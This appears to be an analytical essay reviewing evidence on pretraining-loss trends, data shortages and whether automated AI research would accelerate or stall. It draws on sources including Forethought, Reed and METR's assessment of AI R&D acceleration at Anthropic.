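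Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that growth in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 2% a year to about 17% a year.

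Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

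*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. So for about three years, OpenAI made its models far more capable with hardly any improvement in how well they predicted text.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in models with downloadable weights came without better text prediction. He fitted the scores of 19 reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to each base model's loss and the release date. The models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving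 by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better text prediction.

Practice environments account for only part of that half, which also includes gains from better reasoning at the time of use and from distillation from stronger models. Open developers can draw on distillation more easily than a company at the frontier can. Still, on this evidence, a complete halt in pretraining would roughly halve the rate of progress rather than end it.

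### How solid is the acceleration?

The change of slope is based on few data points and a single kind of text, and Mowshowitz lists several reasons to doubt it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. That change could not by itself explain a break in 2026, but it could distort the earlier slope. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

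Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code even if they had improved at nothing else. Ivanov tested his open models on code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not directly answer the objection, because OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more sharply than the open models' developers did. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output might also predict it unusually well.

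Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds a little evidence. An AI-written summary by the Swedish news site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years, when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

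According to the same summary, METR estimates OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, but two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat. If that is right, the newer models gained more from pretraining than the earlier ones did, and less from longer thinking.

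The comparison with Anthropic fits a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining. It solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute that had become available in the meantime. The loss would then have fallen steeply after a long flat stretch because OpenAI was catching up. If so, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog, and the next few models should provide a test.

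### What this implies for a data wall

OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, so a shortage of text had not already stopped progress in pretraining. A shortage doesn't seem to explain the flat stretch before then either, because Anthropic's loss kept falling over the same years and both companies had the same public web to draw on.

A wall need not be a sudden stop, however. The Chinchilla study fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens as

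L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

If text runs out, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking. That term is 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion, so twenty times as much text would lower the loss by only about 0.05. That is less than a third of the amount by which the loss of OpenAI's models now falls in a year. The comparison is very rough, because the constants describe a general mixture of text rather than OpenAI's code, and 300 trillion tokens is far beyond the range of the original experiments. Even so, OpenAI is unlikely to have achieved the recent fall simply by finding more text of the same kind.

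The remaining explanations are larger models, better training methods, better data selection, a mixture with more code, and synthetic text, in unknown proportions. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. To answer the question about data, the chart would also need to show how many different human-written tokens each model was trained on and how many times they were repeated. If the human-written total had stayed level since 2025 while the loss kept falling, developers would have good evidence that pretraining can continue past the limit on human-written data. If the total had grown several times over, that limit might still lie ahead.

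## Would automated AI research speed up or stall without new human data?

If AI systems took over AI research, they might improve AI software ever faster without much new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. AI would then soon pass the point where people could supply better training data. Losing that supply would probably slow the explosion, and it could end the acceleration if the loss slowed progress more with each advance. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does this. Competence at work outside AI research is more likely to have to wait for data from real jobs.

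### Three shortages and three phases

The most detailed case that progress would keep accelerating is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in September. The article distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- quantity, when developers need more data of a kind they already have, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty;
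- quality, when they need data that shows the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems;
- coverage, when they need data on skills that their collection leaves out, such as how someone builds a financial model, if the collection holds only finished models.

The article also divides the future into three phases. First, AI improves until it matches human researchers at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre. Finally, AI learns the many other jobs in the economy.

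Forethought concedes the most about the first phase. Code is plentiful, but there are far fewer records of good research judgement, such as how someone decides which experiment to run. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the work. Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, so the title's confident claim applies only to what happens after automation.

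An earlier essay, *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, argued that progress could stall in this first phase. It replied to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a superhuman coder speeds up AI research fivefold by March 2027, and argued that the forecasters had overlooked a shortage of suitable long-form data. Developers have since learned to generate a lot of long-form data, but mainly for work that a program can check.

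Forethought argues that the quantity of data wouldn't limit the explosion itself. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Compute stays roughly constant during such an explosion, so training sets couldn't grow by orders of magnitude anyway. Researchers can also reuse the same data in each experiment.

This is convincing, but it makes data quality matter more. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better data supplied about two-thirds of past software gains. If data stopped improving and model recipes kept their old pace, progress would be a third as fast. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. On Patel and Han's figures, data would have to keep improving at a quarter of its old pace or better to avoid a delay that long. Forethought acknowledges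 that if better data becomes much harder to get, forecasts of an explosion, including its own, have been too aggressive.

### Going beyond the best human data

Most improvements in data quality so far have moved training data closer to the best that people produce. Filters remove poor text, and companies pay experts for demonstrations. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its Project Mercury. Forethought calls the quality of the best human data the "human-quality ceiling". Above that ceiling, people can't supply better examples, so AI has to create them.

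A developer can improve a model without new human data in two main ways. It can set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, so that the model earns reward for solutions no person could have written. It can also let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train the next model to produce the result directly. The next model can repeat the process from a higher starting point. This takes more compute than copying an expert.

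Both methods depend on recognising a better answer, which is easy for a mathematics problem with a known solution but much harder for research. Some ideas can only be judged in a large training run, so checking an idea could take far more compute than proposing it.

Forethought expects this first effect to be small. Data has already come close to the ceiling in many fields, and if software progress has not slowed there, losing human help may not matter much. But the overall pace of progress is a poor measure of this effect, because other gains can hide it. Forethought says that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, while new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up.

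Progress might even speed up once AI has passed the ceiling. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress. Forethought thinks a speed-up is less likely, because collecting data that already exists in some form seems quite different from creating it from nothing.

### Techniques nobody has written about

The second obstacle, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", comes from new ideas. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned how the Transformer works from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and could not have learned it nearly as well from the original paper alone.

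If an AI system invents a design to replace the Transformer, the next model might have only a few AI-written papers from which to learn about it. An AI that matched human researchers at working with Transformers could then be worse than them at working with the new design. A company could avoid techniques that its AI handles badly, but it would then give up some of the best ideas.

AI could write the missing tutorials and practise using the new technique. This would take extra work, because the material has to be plentiful and varied, and purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human writing. The experiments described earlier give only a rough idea of how much work. Qu's small model needed only 300 worked examples, followed by RL, to master sequences of operations, but it already knew each operation. The individual operations in a new way of building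 AI might be unfamiliar too. Moonshot AI's rewritten texts only modestly improved a model's recall of facts.

Forethought expects the tax to be temporary. Once AI can learn from as little material as people do, a new technique will be no harder for it to learn than for them. AI could eventually have the advantage, since nobody has years of experience with a brand-new technique and thousands of copies of a model could practise it at the same time.

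A reader commenting on the newsletter version from Forethought argues that acceleration might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. In the reader's view, good judgement about what to research has to be rebuilt as a field changes, which may require learning from few examples. Forethought instead expects an explosion to produce that efficiency.

### When a penalty stops the acceleration

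Forethought mainly argues that a data shortage would slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage made each step 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

A longer series shows how much depends on the penalty staying constant. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The total for all of them is

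12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

A constant 50% penalty raises this to 60 months. If the penalty instead multiplies by g at every step, each advance takes 0.7 · g times as long as the previous one. Progress then accelerates only if g is less than 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

| Penalty | First three advances, in months | First ten advances | All advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0, 8.4, 5.9 | 39 months | 40 months |
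| Always 1.5 times | 18.0, 12.6, 8.8 | 58 months | 60 months |
| Starts at 1.5 times, grows 1.2-fold per advance | 18.0, 15.1, 12.7 | 93 months | 113 months |
| Starts at 1.5 times, grows 1.5-fold per advance | 18.0, 18.9, 19.8 | 226 months | no limit |

These numbers are made up to test the logic, and no real process could produce an infinite series of advances. They support Forethought's claim that a constant penalty, however large, does not stop progress from accelerating. But if the penalty grows just 1.2-fold with each advance, the whole series takes nearly three times as long, which exceeds the twofold delay that would surprise Forethought. If it grows 1.5-fold, each advance takes 5% longer than the last, so progress slows down.

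The faster progress would otherwise accelerate, the more the penalty would have to grow to cancel the acceleration. In Forethought's example, where the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, the penalty would have to quadruple. If each step took 95% as long as the last, growth of about 5% per step would be enough. A small disagreement about data could therefore decide the outcome if the underlying acceleration is slight, but hardly matter if it is large.

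A constant penalty that begins partway through could also look like a stall. If it started with the second advance, that advance would take 12.6 months, slightly longer than the first, and the third would take 8.8 months. Someone who saw only the first two advances might wrongly conclude that acceleration had ended.

Forethought expects a constant penalty because it thinks every step beyond human level lacks human data to the same degree. But that lack may not affect every step equally. The penalty could grow if each new technique moves the field further from anything people have written about, or if AI's results become harder to check. It could shrink if AI gets better at producing training data and at learning from little of it, and automated researchers would presumably be working on both.

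Researchers could test this on a small scale by teaching a model a sequence of invented techniques, each building on the last and none in its pretraining data, and measuring how much material it needs to master each one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill make a more general case for such work, warning that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

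Even if data is not the limit, compute might be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some inventions help more as training runs grow. They estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing scales developers used, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months at growing scales and about every 13 months at fixed compute. The data article accepts that this dependence on scale could very plausibly block an explosion but classes it as a compute limit, so someone could agree with everything Forethought writes about data and still expect a stall.

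### Skills that need real customers and opponents

Reed doubts that automated AI research would soon produce an AI that is good at everything, because skill requires practice, and practice requires a signal that an attempt worked. For most jobs, Reed argues, that signal comes only from the real world, such as whether customers buy a product or voters accept a candidate. An AI confined to a data centre would get better at its own tests and might never discover that they had stopped measuring useful skill.

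Reed uses drone design as an example. He suspects that no AI company has data showing which of several candidate designs would help Ukraine most. A future model might assist the designers, but to design a better drone on its own, it would need to get advice from soldiers at the front and learn from the crashes of its first prototypes.

Reed argues that more efficient learning would not solve this, because even a thousandfold improvement is useless without relevant data. For example, Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Reed also argues that simulation would not help, because some of the information does not exist yet. People's preferences become known only when they choose, an idea Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

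Reed's argument about preferences gives a stronger reason to expect delay than to expect a limit on what AI could eventually do. Human entrepreneurs can't know in advance what customers will choose either, yet some are much better than others at guessing, testing and adjusting. An AI could have a similar advantage without perfect foresight, but it would still need real customers, which could slow it down.

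Reed also forecasts a delay. He expects superintelligence eventually, after a long period of putting AI to work and collecting data from the results. AI companies might take over one industry after another, or build their own factories and have the workers wear cameras. Organisations that hold data about real work would then have much more bargaining power than they now realise.

In an interview with Transformer, Reed extended the argument to AI research. This work includes designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, running enormous computing clusters and making chips, and much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads. He said that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work for months, the first attempt to train on the recordings would probably fail. These problems could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Reed also expects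 automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

The case for a stall is weaker for AI research than for drones. AI companies do AI research every day, so their models have real problems to practise on, measured results, and experts nearby. Forethought makes this point, and Reed himself treats coding as an exception because Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Chip manufacturing needs other companies' data, but a software intelligence explosion by definition does not depend on better chips.

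### Do learning methods transfer better than trained models?

Forethought replies that Reed's argument applies to trained models but not to the methods that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, can train a network to master either game. Researchers designed the Transformer for language and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved in hunter-gatherers but can learn string theory. On this view, the explosion would only have to produce an AI that could learn a new job from about as much experience as a person needs, not one that already knew every job.

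A training method can work in many environments even if most of what a model learns in one doesn't help it in others. Xi and colleagues used the same RL method to train a copy of a model in each of five environments. Each copy's score rose greatly in the environment where it trained, but little in the others.

However, all five environments allowed unlimited retries and scored every attempt automatically. AlphaZero likewise had the exact rules of each game and could play against itself millions of times. These cases show that a method can transfer between settings with plentiful, reliable feedback, but Reed's objection concerns settings without it. Forethought's examples are also all successes, which leaves out learning methods that never worked outside their original field.

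To find methods that transfer, Forethought proposes that AI researchers develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems, and on a few real jobs. A method that worked on all of these would probably also work on other jobs. Reed answers that researchers in a data centre could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

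Reed and Forethought both appeal to evolution. Reed points out that evolution involved a diverse set of problems. Forethought points out that evolution never selected for mathematics or office work, yet human learning transferred to them. Both are right, so the example shows that a learning method shaped by one set of real problems can work on very different ones, but not that simulated problems would have been enough. Neither estimates how many real tasks an AI company would need alongside the simulated ones, which is the question that matters in practice.

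Some AI developers expect transfer to improve. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge named a lasting gap between simulated practice and real work as a technical problem that might stop superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge thought such a gap unlikely because RL already produces some general skills. John Schulman of Thinking Machines expected models' weakest skills, such as judgement and checking their own work, to keep holding research back. Schulman said researchers do not become 100 times as productive just because a model writes far more code than a person.

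The experiments on transfer support parts of each position. Practice in one or two environments barely helped elsewhere, which supports Forethought's concern about the first phase and Reed's view that models become good at what they practise. Practice in hundreds of environments did help in new ones, though mostly those of a similar kind. A developer could therefore hope to cover AI research by building environments for many parts of it. The results of *MLExpert* are encouraging because practice on prediction competitions also helped with other machine-learning and scientific tasks.

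There is less evidence for transfer from AI research to unrelated jobs. The best evidence of distant transfer comes from a single Surge AI training run on office tasks, which tested a trained model rather than a new learning method. Forethought's hope for the wider economy depends on new learning methods, and no experiment described here tested a method that AI had devised in simulation on real jobs.

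### Faster research and competence at other jobs

Automated AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while AI remained poor at many other jobs. A company can practise and measure in its own laboratory, so research there could accelerate even if progress in law or drone design were slow. Reed's essay and Forethought's argument about the explosion are compatible on this point, but Reed and Forethought disagree about what would follow. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

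That guess rests partly on a calculation. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that occupation. But no recording would be longer than four months, so they would show thousands of decisions in a lawsuit or a building project, but seldom how a two-year project turned out. This is close to Patel's complaint that AI can't practise work whose results take years to arrive. Past records could supply some of the outcomes, but not the detailed steps that led to them.

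Companies might also refuse to share their data, since it often protects them from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, but gives an example in which bargaining still fails. Three companies in the sandwich business each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the last scarce ingredient. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. Even an agreement among all three is unstable, because at least one company would get $3 or less and could hope to get $4 by holding out.

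Forethought is unsure how realistic this is and puts more weight on private arrangements. An AI company could train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use the model. The firm would keep its advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than it would from many firms' combined data. Distrust, employees' resistance and legal limits on customer data could add delay.

Even with perfect data, some delays would remain because some experiments have to run one after another. Transformer reports that the two sides mostly agree on this. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

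### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and holding about 15 interviews.

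METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Unreleased models rule out a single sudden jump followed by a return to the old rate, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

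METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considered this highly uncertain. It also thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

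Readers cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

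### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

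In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged from its published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

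Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It also covers only the speed of progress and whether AI is the likely cause, so it does not show how much human data Anthropic still uses or needs.

### What the acceleration reveals about data

METR's result is evidence against a strong version of the data limit. If a shortage of human text or demonstrations had already nearly halted AI development, Anthropic's progress should not have doubled. But the doubling concerns well-specified tasks, for which developers can most easily create practice tasks and check the results. It is weak evidence about research judgement, and even weaker evidence about jobs outside AI companies.

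People were also still doing the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". An AI that struggles to choose between research directions can still speed up work by writing and running experiments that a person has chosen. The person supplies the kind of judgement that training data rarely covers, and can learn each new technique without millions of tutorials. Forethought's two costs would matter most once AI no longer had this help.

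A calculation by Cotra shows how large AI's contribution might be. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model, researchers' labour and computing for experiments contribute equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If computing power stays the same, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

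This model does not treat data as a separate input. If data were a third input with equal weight and did not improve, output would grow with the cube root of labour, and the same speed-up would need 8 to 27 times as much labour. An observed doubling could therefore occur despite a data shortage, if extra AI labour had so far made up for it. The shortage would show only if labour grew much more and progress did not.

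The figures also fit Forethought's own estimate for when AI alone could do as much research as people alone. Forethought assumes that people and AI together would then do about ten times as much intellectual work, roughly doubling overall progress. METR observed a doubling while people still did essential parts of the research. Either AI assistance can bring much of the speed-up before AI can replace researchers, or these simple models are wrong about how labour turns into progress.

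*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether automated research is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It warns that new evidence may not settle the question, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. To learn how much new human data matters, outsiders would need to know how well Anthropic's models handle techniques that the company invented recently and never published, compared with techniques that people have written about for years. A gap that stayed the same from one generation of models to the next would support Forethought's constant penalty, while a widening gap would favour a stall.
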